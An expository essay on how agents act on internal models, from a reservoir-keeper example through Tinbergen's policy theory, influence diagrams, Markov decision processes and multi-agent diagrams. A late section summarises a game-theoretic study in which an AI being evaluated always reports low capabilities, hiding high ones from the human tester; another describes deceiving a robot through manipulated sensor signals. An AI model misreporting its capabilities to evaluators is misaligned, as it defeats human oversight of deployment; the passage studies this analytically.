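# How limited agents act on internal models of goals, instruments and rules

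## What does it mean to act on an internal model?

An internal model is an agent's own representation of its situation. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm, a government or a machine. It chooses among actions in a world too large for it to take in fully, so it relies on a simplified model of some things it wants, some things it can change, and how it believes the two connect. Psychologists, economists, control engineers and decision theorists (who study how choices should follow from beliefs and aims) have all developed theories of such models, mostly in separate vocabularies.

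Suppose a man looks after a small reservoir. He wants enough water behind the dam to supply the town through the dry months, but he doesn't want any to run over the top, which could wash the dam away. The amount of stored water and the overtopping are his *goal variables*, variables whose value an agent tries to raise, lower or hold in a range. The one thing he can set directly is a gate at the foot of the dam. A variable that an agent can set directly is an *instrument*. He also believes that rain raises the water level and that opening the gate lowers it. Each belief is a *rule*, a relation between variables that the agent takes to hold. On a stormy evening, he looks at the water, considers the rain to come, works out where the level would be by morning with the gate shut and with it half open, and then adjusts the gate.

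This is a case of acting on a model because the keeper works out what to do. A successor who knows only to open the gate when the water touches a red mark might do just as well for years. But if the town doubled its demand or the gate jammed halfway, he would have no model for working out a response, whereas the keeper could apply his old rules to the new case. There are theorems about how far an agent can get the successor's way and whether broad competence requires a model.

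Accounts of the idea usually start with Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who, according to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William*, spent the Second World War studying the human factor in military control panels and cockpits. *What are mental models?*, an online introduction to the psychology of reasoning, gives priority to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described a reasoner as forming a diagram of the state of things and then experimenting on it mentally. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) divided the process into three steps. A thinker translates an external process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into the world by building something or recognising that a prediction has come true. The keeper makes the first translation when he glances at a wet wall and a dark sky and registers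 "high" and "rain coming", and he translates back when he puts his hand to the wheel.

Craik defined a model broadly, as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, by which he meant that it works in the same way in the respects under consideration. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines several oscillations into one that follows the height of the water at a given place. A model is cheaper, faster and more convenient to use than the real thing, which is why engineers tried out the design of the liner *Queen Mary* on a model in a tank. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. The model needs to include actions because a model of the lake that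 left out the gate would let the keeper forecast a flood but wouldn't help him prevent one.

Craik offered all this as a hypothesis. He called the anatomical evidence for it scanty and allowed that minds may also work in other ways. Still, his definition fits pulleys as well as brains, which makes it easy to apply in other fields, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the "world models" of present-day machine learning back to him. The paper also uses the standard term *state* for the condition of the environment at a given moment. The current state and the agent's action together determine the next state. For the keeper, the state includes the water in the lake and the wetness of the ground on the hills. Much of the state is usually hidden, so the agent has to hold a belief about it, a set of probabilities over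 the possible states, and revise that belief as observations come in.

A *policy* is a mapping from what the agent has observed to what it does. The red-mark instruction is a policy. So is "one turn of the wheel for every hand's breadth above the mark, and two if there is cloud on the hills". A policy covers future evenings, and the keeper can use his model to compare several policies before he chooses one.

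### Targets, instruments and a count

The vocabulary of goals and instruments owes most to the theory of economic policy, especially the work of Jan Tinbergen, the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, who won the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969 (Cornelisse and van Dijk, 2006). To explain events, economists usually take tax rates and public spending as known and calculate employment or the trade balance from them. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, pointed out that a government must instead start with targets for employment and the trade balance and work out how to set its instruments. Tinbergen (1959) described the problem in general terms as finding the means to given aims. The keeper can use the same rules for both kinds of calculation. He can predict where the water will stand tomorrow if he leaves the gate half open, or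 work out which opening will bring it to a chosen mark.

Each target adds an equation that the instrument settings must satisfy, and each instrument adds an unknown. If there are fewer unknowns than equations, there is generally no solution, although some target values may still be reachable. This is the reason for Tinbergen's counting rule, that a policymaker needs at least as many independent instruments as independent targets to reach any chosen values of those targets. *How econometric models help policy makers* (Don, 2004) describes one of Tinbergen's own examples, in which the two targets were production and the balance of payments and the two instruments were government spending and the exchange rate.

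Having enough instruments is necessary but not sufficient, because the instruments must also be independent, meaning that they move the targets in different proportions. Suppose the town asks the keeper for an exact lake level at the end of the week and an exact flow in the river below the dam. With one gate he can't control both, because the opening that gives the right flow leaves the lake level dependent on the rain. A second gate that empties into the same river doesn't help, because each gate lowers the lake and feeds the river in the same proportion, so only their combined outflow matters. With an outlet into an irrigation canal instead, he can set the gate for the river and then use the canal to bring the lake down to the required level. Mathematicians express the need for independent instruments as a condition on the *rank* of the system of equations.

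Instruments have limits. If the lake is already too low once the river has its share, the solution to the equations may require the canal to run backwards, which it cannot do. Don reports that Tinbergen expected a first solution would often break some technical or political constraint, which the planner would then have to add to the problem. The count also applies only to targets with exact values. The keeper's original aims allow a range between too little water and too much, and a single gate will often keep the lake within that range.

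In the full version of Tinbergen's theory, the policymaker has a *welfare function*, which assigns a number to every combination of outcomes, and chooses the settings that maximise it. Tinbergen thought that in practice nobody would manage to write such a function down, so he offered fixed targets as a short cut. Half a century later, in a discussion paper for the same planning bureau, Don found that Dutch ministers proposed settings, the bureau's experts ran them through the model, and the two sides argued over the results and tried again, without using either a welfare function or fixed targets. Don thought that Tinbergen's concepts had lasted, along with the counting condition and the division of labour in which one party is responsible for the goals and the other for the rules.

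The short cut leaves out how much worse one miss is than another, and how likely each is. Decision theory brings both in through *expected utility*. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the products:

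EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The standard recommendation is to take the action with the largest sum. A small chance of losing the dam can then outweigh a large chance of a slightly fuller lake.

Preparing for average rainfall instead of doing the sum is harmless only under certain conditions, which, according to Don, the econometrician Henri Theil worked out in the 1950s. One condition is that welfare be a quadratic function of the targets, which makes overshooting a target exactly as bad as undershooting it by the same amount. Don doubts that economic policy often meets this condition, because setbacks get policymakers into more trouble than windfalls do. The keeper's problem certainly does not meet it, because a foot too little water means a ban on watering gardens, while a foot too much may destroy the dam.

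### Two ways to observe a rule

"To observe a rule" can mean to notice a regularity, as when somebody watches a lake for a year and sees that it rises a day after rain, or to comply with a requirement, such as a speed limit. Here, a *rule* is always a relation that the agent takes to be regular. A requirement that the agent complies with, and which restricts what it may do, is a *norm*.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, gives a good test for telling descriptions from prescriptions, which is to see what has to be corrected when there is a mismatch. Laws of nature are descriptions, true or false, and if nature departs from one, the description needs correcting. Laws of the state are prescriptions and have no truth-value. When people disobey, the authority first tries to correct the people, though it sometimes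 changes the law. Suppose the water board forbids the keeper to open the gate more than halfway while there are boats on the river, and he believes that a half-open gate always lowers the lake by morning. If he finds the lake higher one morning with the gate half open, his belief was wrong and he should amend it, since a big enough storm can fill the lake faster than the gate drains it. If he opens the gate fully while there are boats on the river, the prohibition stands and he has to answer for breaking it. The prohibition limits which settings he may use, and rules like his belief about the half-open gate connect the permitted settings with their consequences.

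Some sentences that look like norms contain a rule. Von Wright's example is "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it". He held that this directive is neither descriptive nor prescriptive, but that anyone who gives it presupposes the fact that the hut will not be habitable unless somebody heats it. "If you want to save the dam, open the gate before the storm" can likewise be divided into a goal variable, an instrument and a rule. The fact about gates and storms holds even for someone who does not care about the dam, to whom the advice does not apply.

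A rule can also describe how people follow a norm. Suppose the farmers downstream close their intakes on Sundays because the board requires it. The requirement is a norm for the farmers, but the keeper can treat it as a regularity in how much water they take and plan around it. Such regularities are fragile. If the board drops the requirement, the keeper's rule becomes false although nothing about the water has changed. Ragnar Frisch, who with Tinbergen founded the theory of economic policy, wanted models for policy advice to contain only what he called autonomous relations, which one can expect to hold whatever else in the model changes. As Don recounts, Frisch doubted that many regularities of human behaviour would survive a change in the institutions behind them.

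Philosophers mostly use "rule" for norms rather than descriptive generalisations. Von Wright keeps the word for the rules of games and of grammar, which determine what counts as a correct move. *Regulative rules* (Reiland, 2023) uses it for general requirements, prohibitions and permissions that are in force because an authority enacted them or a community accepts them. The paper also mentions that the philosopher Max Black distinguished four senses of the word and thought the bare descriptive generalisation a degenerate case. This section uses the word in that descriptive sense. New York's traffic rules, which are rules in Reiland's sense, apply even to a visitor who has never heard of them, but a rule in an internal model is one of the agent's own beliefs, so it exists only because the agent holds it, and it may be false.

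### What the keeper cannot see, represent or work out

An agent with a model can fall short in several quite different ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because the remedies differ.

The simplest is a limit of *perception*. The keeper knows that soaked ground sheds rain faster than dry ground, but he cannot see how wet the hills are. His model includes the variable, but he doesn't know its value. He can guess, attach probabilities to his guesses, and improve them by walking up the valley or paying for a gauge. The Shanghai team treat this as the normal condition of any agent in the physical world. Such an agent observes only a small region, and events outside that region keep affecting what happens inside it.

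A limit of *representation* is harder to notice from the inside. Streams carry silt into the reservoir every year, so the same mark on the wall comes to stand for less water. The keeper's model assumes a fixed relation between the level and the stock of water. Because the model leaves out silt, he has never given silt any probability, which is different from thinking it unlikely. A finer gauge would not help, because he would still infer the wrong stock from the level, only more precisely. Craik thought something of the kind was unavoidable. A working model is an analogy, and because it differs from its object it is "bound somewhere to break down", either by having properties that the object lacks or by lacking properties that the object has. Leaving things out can also be useful, since a keeper who tried to represent every stream and stone would never get to operating the gate. "To get a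 clear view, things must be stylized", Tinbergen wrote in 1936, in Don's translation, and he thought the alternative was barrenness.

The last limit is *computation*. Suppose the keeper can see everything his model has a place for, and his rules are all true. What he knows then implies the best way to run the gate over the coming month, but he may still be unable to find it. If the gate has five positions and he sets it once a day, thirty days allow 5³⁰ different schedules, over 900 billion billion of them. Some methods exploit the structure of such problems to rule out most of the schedules unexamined, but those methods take effort too, and the storm may arrive before he finishes. He needs more time, a quicker method, or a willingness to act before he has finished, because better instruments and truer beliefs would not help him here.

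Easing one limit often makes another worse. If the keeper learns about silt and adds it to his model, he has one more quantity that he cannot see from the dam. If he also adds the wetness of the hills and the farmers' habits, his model of the valley becomes more accurate, but he has many more cases to work through before dark.

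## How do formal models write down what an agent wants, controls and believes?

The keeper can explain that rain fills the lake, the gate drains it, and he wants as much water as the dam will safely hold. This leaves out whether he knows how hard it is raining when he sets the gate, and how much water he would give up to be rid of a small risk to the dam. An *influence diagram* records both. It is a graph of the variables in a decision, with a table of numbers behind most of them. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, credit the definition to Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who published it in 1981.

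### Nodes and arrows

*Chance nodes*, usually drawn as circles, stand for events the decision maker doesn't directly control. *Decision nodes*, usually squares, stand for what the decision maker does directly control, and *utility nodes*, usually diamonds, stand for how good the outcome is. *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013) gives this division but calls the diamonds "value nodes". To model one evening at the dam, the keeper needs a circle for the rain (light or heavy), a square for the gate (open or shut), another circle for the lake's level in the morning, and a diamond for how good the outcome is.

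The meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends. If it ends at a circle, the probabilities of that event may depend on the variable where the arrow starts. If it ends at the diamond, the utility depends on that variable. If it ends at a square, it is an *information link*, which means that the agent will know the variable's value by the time it decides. For example, an arrow from the rain to the morning level means that the level may depend on the rain, and an arrow from the rain to the gate means that the keeper will know about the rain when deciding how to set the gate.

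In the model, light rain has a probability of 0.7 and heavy rain 0.3. The keeper's rule determines the morning level from the rain and the gate. With the gate shut, light rain leaves the lake full and heavy rain makes it overtop the dam. With the gate open, heavy rain leaves the lake slightly below full and light rain leaves it well below full. The keeper gives a full lake a utility of 10, a lake slightly below full 6, a lake well below full 4, and an overtopped dam −20.

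The gate is an instrument because it is drawn as a square, and the morning level is a goal variable because it has an arrow into the diamond. A rule is an arrow together with its table. The arrow from the gate to the level shows that the gate affects the level, and its table gives the size of the effect.

*Theory-Based Inductive Learning* (2013) points out that an arrow between two circles marks only a possible dependence. Adding one need not change what the diagram means, since the new table can repeat the same probabilities in every row. The diagram's commitments therefore lie in the arrows its author leaves out. If the keeper draws no arrow from the farmers' habits to the rain, he commits himself to the claim that the rain doesn't depend directly on those habits. He makes no such claim about silt, because his diagram has no node for it.

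An influence diagram cannot contain a loop. Tonight's water level affects how the keeper sets the gate, which affects tomorrow's level, so the diagram needs a separate node for each night's level. A decision tree, an older way to draw such problems, has a branch for every combination of choices and events. For thirty evenings, with two gate settings and two kinds of rain each evening, the tree has over a billion billion endpoints, while an influence diagram needs thirty copies of the same few nodes.

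### What seeing the rain is worth

Suppose first that the keeper sets the gate before the rain starts, so there is no link from rain to gate. He can only choose one setting for all nights:

EU(shut) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

EU(open) = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6

He should open the gate, and on seven nights out of ten he will waste water by doing so.

When the link is added, the keeper's policy can depend on his *information state*. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023) uses this term for a combination of values that the agent might observe. With two kinds of rain and two gate settings, there are four policies.

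| Policy | Light rain | Heavy rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shut | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Always open | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Open only in heavy rain | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Open only in light rain | 4 | −20 | −3.2 |

The best policy yields 8.8 with the link and 4.6 without it, so seeing the rain is worth 4.2. Decision theorists call this difference the *value of information*. The keeper should buy a rain gauge if it costs less than 4.2 in the same units. If an agent's tables are right, the value can't be negative, because he can ignore what he sees. It is zero when nothing he might see would change what he does.

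Most observations are less reliable than that. Suppose the keeper only hears a forecast, which is right four times in five whether the night turns out light or heavy. The diagram gains a circle for the forecast, with an arrow into it from the rain. An information link from the forecast to the gate replaces the one from the rain. Opening the gate lowers his payoff by 6 on a light night and raises it by 26 on a heavy one, so he should open it whenever his probability of heavy rain is above 6/32, or about 0.19. A forecast of heavy rain moves that probability from 0.3 to 0.63, and a forecast of light rain moves it to just under 0.10. He should therefore follow the forecast, which gives him an expected payoff of 6.4, 1.8 more than he could expect without it.

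*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes solving a diagram as finding the best policy, with one decision rule for each square. The solver can then replace each square with a circle whose table is the decision rule. The result is a *Bayesian network*, a graph of chance nodes only, which can be used to calculate how likely an outcome is if the agent follows that policy. If the keeper follows the forecast, the chance of water going over the dam is 0.06.

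### Where a norm goes

Influence diagrams have no special node for norms. Suppose the water board forbids the keeper from opening the gate this week. He can add this rule to his diagram in two ways, which lead to different decisions.

He can treat it as a ban and rule out every policy that opens the gate. Only "always shut" remains, with an expected utility of 1. The gauge is then worthless to him, because he must keep the gate shut whatever it reads.

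Or he can treat it as a penalty, with an arrow from the gate to the diamond and a deduction of, say, 10 whenever he opens the gate. If he can't see the rain, opening now has an expected utility of −5.4, so he keeps the gate shut. If he can see the rain, he opens it on heavy nights, since 6 − 10 is better than −20, and his expected utility is 5.8. The board would need a penalty above 26 to keep the gate shut on a heavy night, but anything above 3.6 is enough if the keeper can't see the rain. So whether a penalty works depends on the agent's information links as well as the penalty's size.

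The ban is closer to what a norm is. The penalty makes breaking the norm one more outcome that the agent would rather avoid but can weigh against others, which may better describe a keeper who obeys only because of the fine. An infinite penalty fails to reproduce the ban if every policy has some small chance of breaking the norm, because every policy is then infinitely bad and the keeper has no way to choose between them.

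Many norms are also conditional. Suppose the board forbids opening the gate only while there are boats on the river. The ban then applies in only some information states, and the keeper needs a link from the boats to the gate. In fog he has no such link, so the only policies certain to comply keep the gate shut whether or not there are boats. If the board instead fined him for opening while there were boats, he would multiply the fine by the probability of boats and might well take the risk.

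### Arrows that are not causes

So far, an arrow into a circle expresses only a probabilistic dependence, so it can point from effect to cause. The keeper could reverse the arrow between rain and forecast, recalculate the probability tables, and get the same advice about the gate. The reversed diagram would mislead him only if he could alter the forecast, because it would then imply that he could make the night dry by doing so. For this reason, Heckerman and Shachter hold that an ordinary influence diagram does not adequately represent causal dependence.

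The difference matters even when nobody tampers. Suppose the keeper's predecessor could see the rain and followed the best policy, opening the gate only on heavy nights. His logbook shows that nights with the gate open were worth 6 and nights with it shut were worth 10. A newcomer who can't see the rain might conclude that shutting the gate is better. If he shuts it every night, he'll average 1, when he could have averaged 4.6.

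Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives notation for the two quantities the newcomer has confused. E(U | A = a) is the average utility among those who in fact did *a*, and E(U(a)) is the average if an outside intervention made everybody do *a*. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act with the highest E(U | A = a), and *causal decision theory* recommends the act with the highest E(U(a)). Sjölander's running example is a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even if smoking does no harm. The rain at the dam corresponds to the gene. A defender of evidential decision theory could answer that the newcomer's choice, unlike his predecessor's, is no evidence about the rain, so the logbook averages are the wrong expectations for him to use.

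*Agent Incentives* (2021) avoids the ambiguity by requiring the arrows to follow the causal structure of the environment, and calls the result a *causal influence diagram*. In one of its examples, a system chooses whether to show a person political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the person's opinion, and both affect the number of clicks, which is the system's utility. Because the arrows are causal, we can ask how many clicks the system would get if the person held the opinion that apolitical posts would have led to.

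Questions about what would have happened need more than causal arrows. If the dam overflowed last night with the gate closed, the keeper may want to know whether it would have held with the gate open. In his table the gate and the rain fix the level exactly, so he keeps the rain at heavy, changes the gate to open, and reads the new level. If the table gave only an even chance of overflow, he'd also have to decide whether the chance factors would have been the same with the gate open. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), Heckerman and Shachter handled this by requiring everything downstream of a decision to be an exact function of the nodes with arrows into it. The statistician Philip Dawid objected that this forces a modeller to make up exact relationships that he may know nothing about.

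### One evening after another

The keeper's diagram covers a single night. A *Markov decision process* covers a whole run of them. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a table of the probabilities of the next state given the present state and the action. The name refers to an assumption about that table, that once one knows the present state and action, the past makes no further difference. The best policy then follows from an equation for V(s), the most that the agent can expect from state *s* onwards:

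V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

R is the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted expected future reward.

A Markov decision process makes explicit that tonight's action changes tomorrow's choices. In the one-night diagram, the value of 4 for a low lake had to account for every shortage that might follow in August. In a Markov decision process, the keeper only has to assign a reward to each day's supply, and the calculation shows how much starting the summer with a low lake reduces later rewards.

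The formalism doesn't show which variables make up the state. Suppose the keeper distinguishes ten lake levels, three degrees of wetness on the hills, and boats or no boats. That makes 60 states, and a table of 3,600 probabilities for each gate setting. His belief that boats have no effect on the water is only implicit in the pattern of those numbers, whereas an influence diagram would show it directly as a missing arrow. The formalism also assumes that the agent sees the whole state before it acts, as if every variable had an information link to the decision, so it can't be used to work out what a gauge is worth.

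A *partially observed Markov decision process* puts that question back. It adds a set of observations and a table giving the probability of each observation in each state. The agent now works from its belief *b* about the state, and the formalism gives an exact rule for revising that belief after action *a* and observation *o*:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum uses the agent's rules to project the old belief forward, and the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The sign ∝ means that the agent then scales the results to add up to one. A policy maps beliefs to actions. The keeper did this for a single night when he used the forecast to update his belief from 0.3 to 0.63 or 0.10 and compared the result with 0.19.

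This form therefore represents only one of the keeper's three limits, perception. The agent may be unsure which state it is in, but it takes the list of states and both tables as given. If the keeper is unsure how fast the gate drains the lake, he can make the drainage rate a hidden part of the state and learn about it, but he can't do the same with silt unless he has thought of it. As for computation, mathematicians often treat the belief as the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. But even two states allow infinitely many beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1, and larger problems usually can't be solved exactly.

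### The agent's diagram and the true one

So far, one diagram has represented both the valley, which determines the payoffs, and the keeper's picture of it, which he uses to choose. Suppose now that heavy rain has a probability of 0.3 but the keeper believes it is 0.1. He calculates an expected payoff of 7 for shutting the gate and 4.2 for opening it, so he shuts it, but his actual average payoff is 1.

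If the keeper had put the chance of rain at 0.2, he would have done no worse than if he had known the true chance, because 0.2 is still above the point where opening becomes the better choice. An error in his model lowers his payoff only when it changes what he does. It can also make him misjudge the value of learning more. If he believes the chance is 0.1, he expects a perfect view of the rain to raise his payoff from 7 to 9.6, a gain of 2.6, so he would refuse to pay 3 for it. It would in fact raise his payoff from 1 to 8.8, a gain of 7.8.

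Sjölander complains that the usual notation of decision theory has no room for this. Authors describe their probabilities as subjective, yet write the same symbols whether they mean the agent's expectations or the true ones, which makes it unclear how a theory would do by any objective measure. His remedy is to add a variable M, the agent's own model, to the equations that describe the world. A causal decision theorist with model *m* takes the act that maximises E(U(a); m), and the world's equations, without *m*, then determine what the act brings about. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) makes a similar division. There is one true causal model that never changes, and an agent who is uncertain both about which model is true and about the particular circumstances. The models she considers may leave out some of the variables. (An agent can go on learning for a long time inside a graph with the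 wrong arrows.)

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, show when a subjective diagram can be grounded in an agent's preferences. If the agent's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a probability and a utility such that the agent prefers one intervention to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. They also work out when the causal model is unique.

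*Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) gives a robot an *intrinsic* model, with its own states, transitions and sensor readings, and describes the world by a separate *extrinsic* model. The two can differ without the robot noticing. The robot finds its position from the strength of the signals it receives from three towers. It assumes that the strength at each tower never changes, and that the signal it receives equals this strength divided by one plus the square of the distance. If it takes the strength at a tower to be 10 and receives 2, it concludes that the tower is 2 units away. But if somebody has turned the tower up to 20, the distance is really 3. A second agent that controls the towers can use such errors to lead the robot to a place the second agent chooses, while the robot believes it has reached its goal.

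The robot's estimate in such a case is *plausible*, in the paper's term, because some position in its intrinsic model fits all three signals. A signal stronger than 10 would fit no position, and only such a contradiction would show the robot that its model had failed. So to deceive the robot undetected, the second agent has to keep the signals consistent with some position in the model. The silt misleads the keeper in the same way, though nobody intends it, because every reading of the mark on the wall fits some amount of water.

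### When the other party has a diagram too

The second agent succeeds because it knows the robot's model as well as the world. Once several agents act on models of each other, each agent's diagram has to include what the others believe. A *multi-agent influence diagram* only partly does this. Each square and diamond in it belongs to a particular agent, and the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. But there is only one diagram, and the standard assumption is that it is correct, that everyone knows it, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

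*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) works through a case where this fails. A human is testing whether an AI system reports its capabilities truthfully. The capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9, and both the human and the AI can see which. The AI reports "high" or "low", and the human decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The human does best to deploy exactly when the report is true, so the AI does best to tell the truth, and these two strategies form an equilibrium.

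The AI, however, believes it is in a different test, which measures dangerous capabilities. Its diagram has no information link from the capabilities to the human's decision, so the human learns only what the AI reports. The human gets 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities. In one equilibrium of this game, the AI always reports "low" and the human deploys whenever it reports "low". Even knowing that the report is uninformative, the human does better by deploying, because the expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, compared with 0 for not deploying.

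When these two policies are combined, the AI always reports "low", and the human, who can see the truth, deploys only when the report is true. This is not an equilibrium in the true diagram, because the AI averages 0.8 and could get 1 by being honest. It isn't one in the AI's diagram either, because the human's policy depends on whether the report is true, which the human can't see in that diagram. Foxabbott and colleagues describe the outcome as an AI that hides its high capabilities and never gets deployed, but that holds only in the one case in ten where the AI has high capabilities. In the other nine, its report happens to be true and the human deploys it, so most of the time nothing would reveal that the AI had misunderstood the test.

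An *incomplete-information multi-agent influence diagram* represents such situations with a list of agents and a set of *subjective diagrams*, one of which is marked as true. Each subjective diagram contains an ordinary multi-agent diagram and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the whole set of subjective diagrams. The definition is deliberately circular, so an agent has beliefs about diagrams that themselves contain beliefs about diagrams, to any depth. The only condition is that agents know their own beliefs, meaning that in any subjective diagram, each agent gives a total probability of 1 to the diagrams in which its beliefs are exactly the same as in that one.

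Two entries are enough to describe the test. In the first, the test is for honesty, the human is certain of the first entry, and the AI is certain of the second. In the second, the test is for capability, and both the human and the AI are certain of the second entry. Together, the entries determine every belief in the tower, such as the human knowing that the AI thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities.

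### Do the agents share a prior?

Game theorists usually simplify such towers by assuming a *common prior*, meaning that all agents start from the same probabilities over possible situations and their beliefs differ only because they have since observed different things. The test rules this out. The AI is certain of the second entry even when the first is true, so a common prior would have to give the first entry probability zero. No observation could then make the human certain of the first entry. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook in which Maschler, Solan and Zamir state that situations compatible with a common prior are a vanishingly small share of all possible situations.

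The earlier *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) already let agents hold models of one another. It builds a graph in which every node, or *block*, is itself a multi-agent influence diagram. Inside a block, a special chance node represents one agent's beliefs about which block another agent is using to make a given decision. Gal and Pfeffer say that it is natural to relax the assumption of a common prior in these networks, contrary to Foxabbott and colleagues, who describe the networks as resting on that assumption and drop it in their own framework. Gal and Pfeffer give the example of a baseball manager, Bob, who is sure that a runner is slow and thinks it 80 per cent likely that the other manager believes the runner is fast. Two blocks that differ only in the runner's speed are enough to represent this.

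The more certain difference between the two frameworks is how they predict what agents do. Gal and Pfeffer convert the whole network into one large multi-agent diagram and look for a Nash equilibrium. From it they derive two policies for each decision: the best response given the agent's beliefs, and the policy the agent actually plays. These can differ because an agent can expect that it will itself use the wrong block. In their example, a toothpaste company knows that advertising would raise its chance of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7, but also knows that once it has advertised it will believe the chance is 0.9 and produce too much. They conclude that the company should foresee this and not advertise. The idea is sound, but their payoffs don't support the conclusion. Even at the true probability of 0.7, the company does better to raise production after advertising, with an expected profit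 of 28 against 23, so the bias does no harm.

They also tried the method on rock-paper-scissors. Their program allowed for an opponent that followed a prediction drawn from past moves, one that played to beat someone who expected that, or one a further step ahead. It estimated from the play which type it faced and responded accordingly. It beat all ten of the leading programs from an earlier competition over matches of 3,000 rounds. The conditions favoured it somewhat, because the experimenters had stopped the strongest program from switching to random play when it was losing. They had also limited all opponents to the last hundred rounds of history, although their own program used only four. Still, the result is evidence that modelling how the opponent models you can help, at least in a game where the equilibrium policy only breaks even.

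### Why not Nash equilibrium?

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their diagrams also have Nash equilibria, provided that there are finitely many subjective diagrams and moves and that agents forget nothing. They then argue that these equilibria are poor predictions. A policy has to cover every information state in every subjective diagram, including diagrams that the agent is sure are fictitious. In the test example, the human is certain that the test is one of honesty. What the human's policy prescribes for a capability test therefore can't affect the human's expected utility, so tossing a coin there is a best response. The AI, which believes that the test is one of capability, is then responding to a coin toss, even though it believes that the human takes the capability test seriously and would never toss a coin.

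If the human decides by coin toss, the AI expects the same payoff from any report, so every reporting policy it could adopt is part of some Nash equilibrium, and the concept can't predict which one it will adopt. *Bayesian equilibrium* is stricter. It requires a best response in every listed diagram, whether or not that diagram is true, which would rule out the coin toss. Foxabbott and colleagues don't use it because it applies to a stage of the game before the agents have their beliefs, and their diagrams don't represent that stage. A Bayesian equilibrium can also fail to exist when the space of possible beliefs is too large. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) cites a game with finitely many actions and no such equilibrium. It proves that one exists for a wide class of games if a single product probability measure gives probability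 zero only to events that have probability zero for every player. Even within the AI's own diagram, there is also a mirror-image equilibrium in which the AI always reports "high" and the human deploys only on "high".

Their alternative, the *recursive best response*, uses a finite tower instead of an infinite one. The agent at the bottom treats everyone else's policy as fixed, so it faces an ordinary one-person influence diagram and can solve it by maximising expected utility. The modeller then writes that solution into the level above as a fixed policy, replacing the beliefs that produced it. This removes one level from the tower, and the modeller repeats the step until every agent in the true diagram has a policy.

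In the test this takes three steps, starting from the assumption that the AI believes the human expects a truthful report. A human who is testing for danger and trusts the report deploys on "low" and refuses on "high". The AI expects this, so it always reports "low". The actual human foresees that, checks the real capabilities, and deploys only when the report is true. This is the behaviour that was not an equilibrium in either diagram, and at each step the agent's choice follows from its own beliefs.

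The answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the AI instead believed that the human expected it to report at random, the human in its diagram would learn nothing from the report and would deploy anyway, for the expected 0.4, so the AI would have no reason to hide anything. Foxabbott and colleagues defend their starting assumption only tentatively. They suggest that truthfulness may be the default expectation, and that the AI may not think the human sees it as a utility maximiser. They present the method as guaranteeing common knowledge of rationality, but under this defence an agent at the lowest level of nested beliefs always treats another agent as following a fixed habit.

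## How much of the world must a capable agent model, and how much can it?

An influence diagram describes an agent that has a model, but it doesn't show whether the agent needs one or could manage, like the keeper's successor, with only a red mark to go by. To perform at a given level, an agent must know at least a certain amount about its world, but its size limits how much it can know. There are proofs about both limits, though they rest on different assumptions about the world.

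### Is every good regulator a model?

A *regulator* keeps some variable within a desired range, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than their paper's title. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that it covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". By a model, Conant and Ashby meant something that behaves like a coarse-grained copy of the system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) think the theorem does not establish that even these regulators are models in this sense. On their reading,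 it shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed pattern of responses as the model. But the pattern may assign the same action to every state, so a gate welded half open would count as a model of the lake if half open were always the best position.

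Virgo and colleagues repair the claim by changing what it means to have a model. They start from a *good set*, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. An agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the agent and environment never leave once they start in it.

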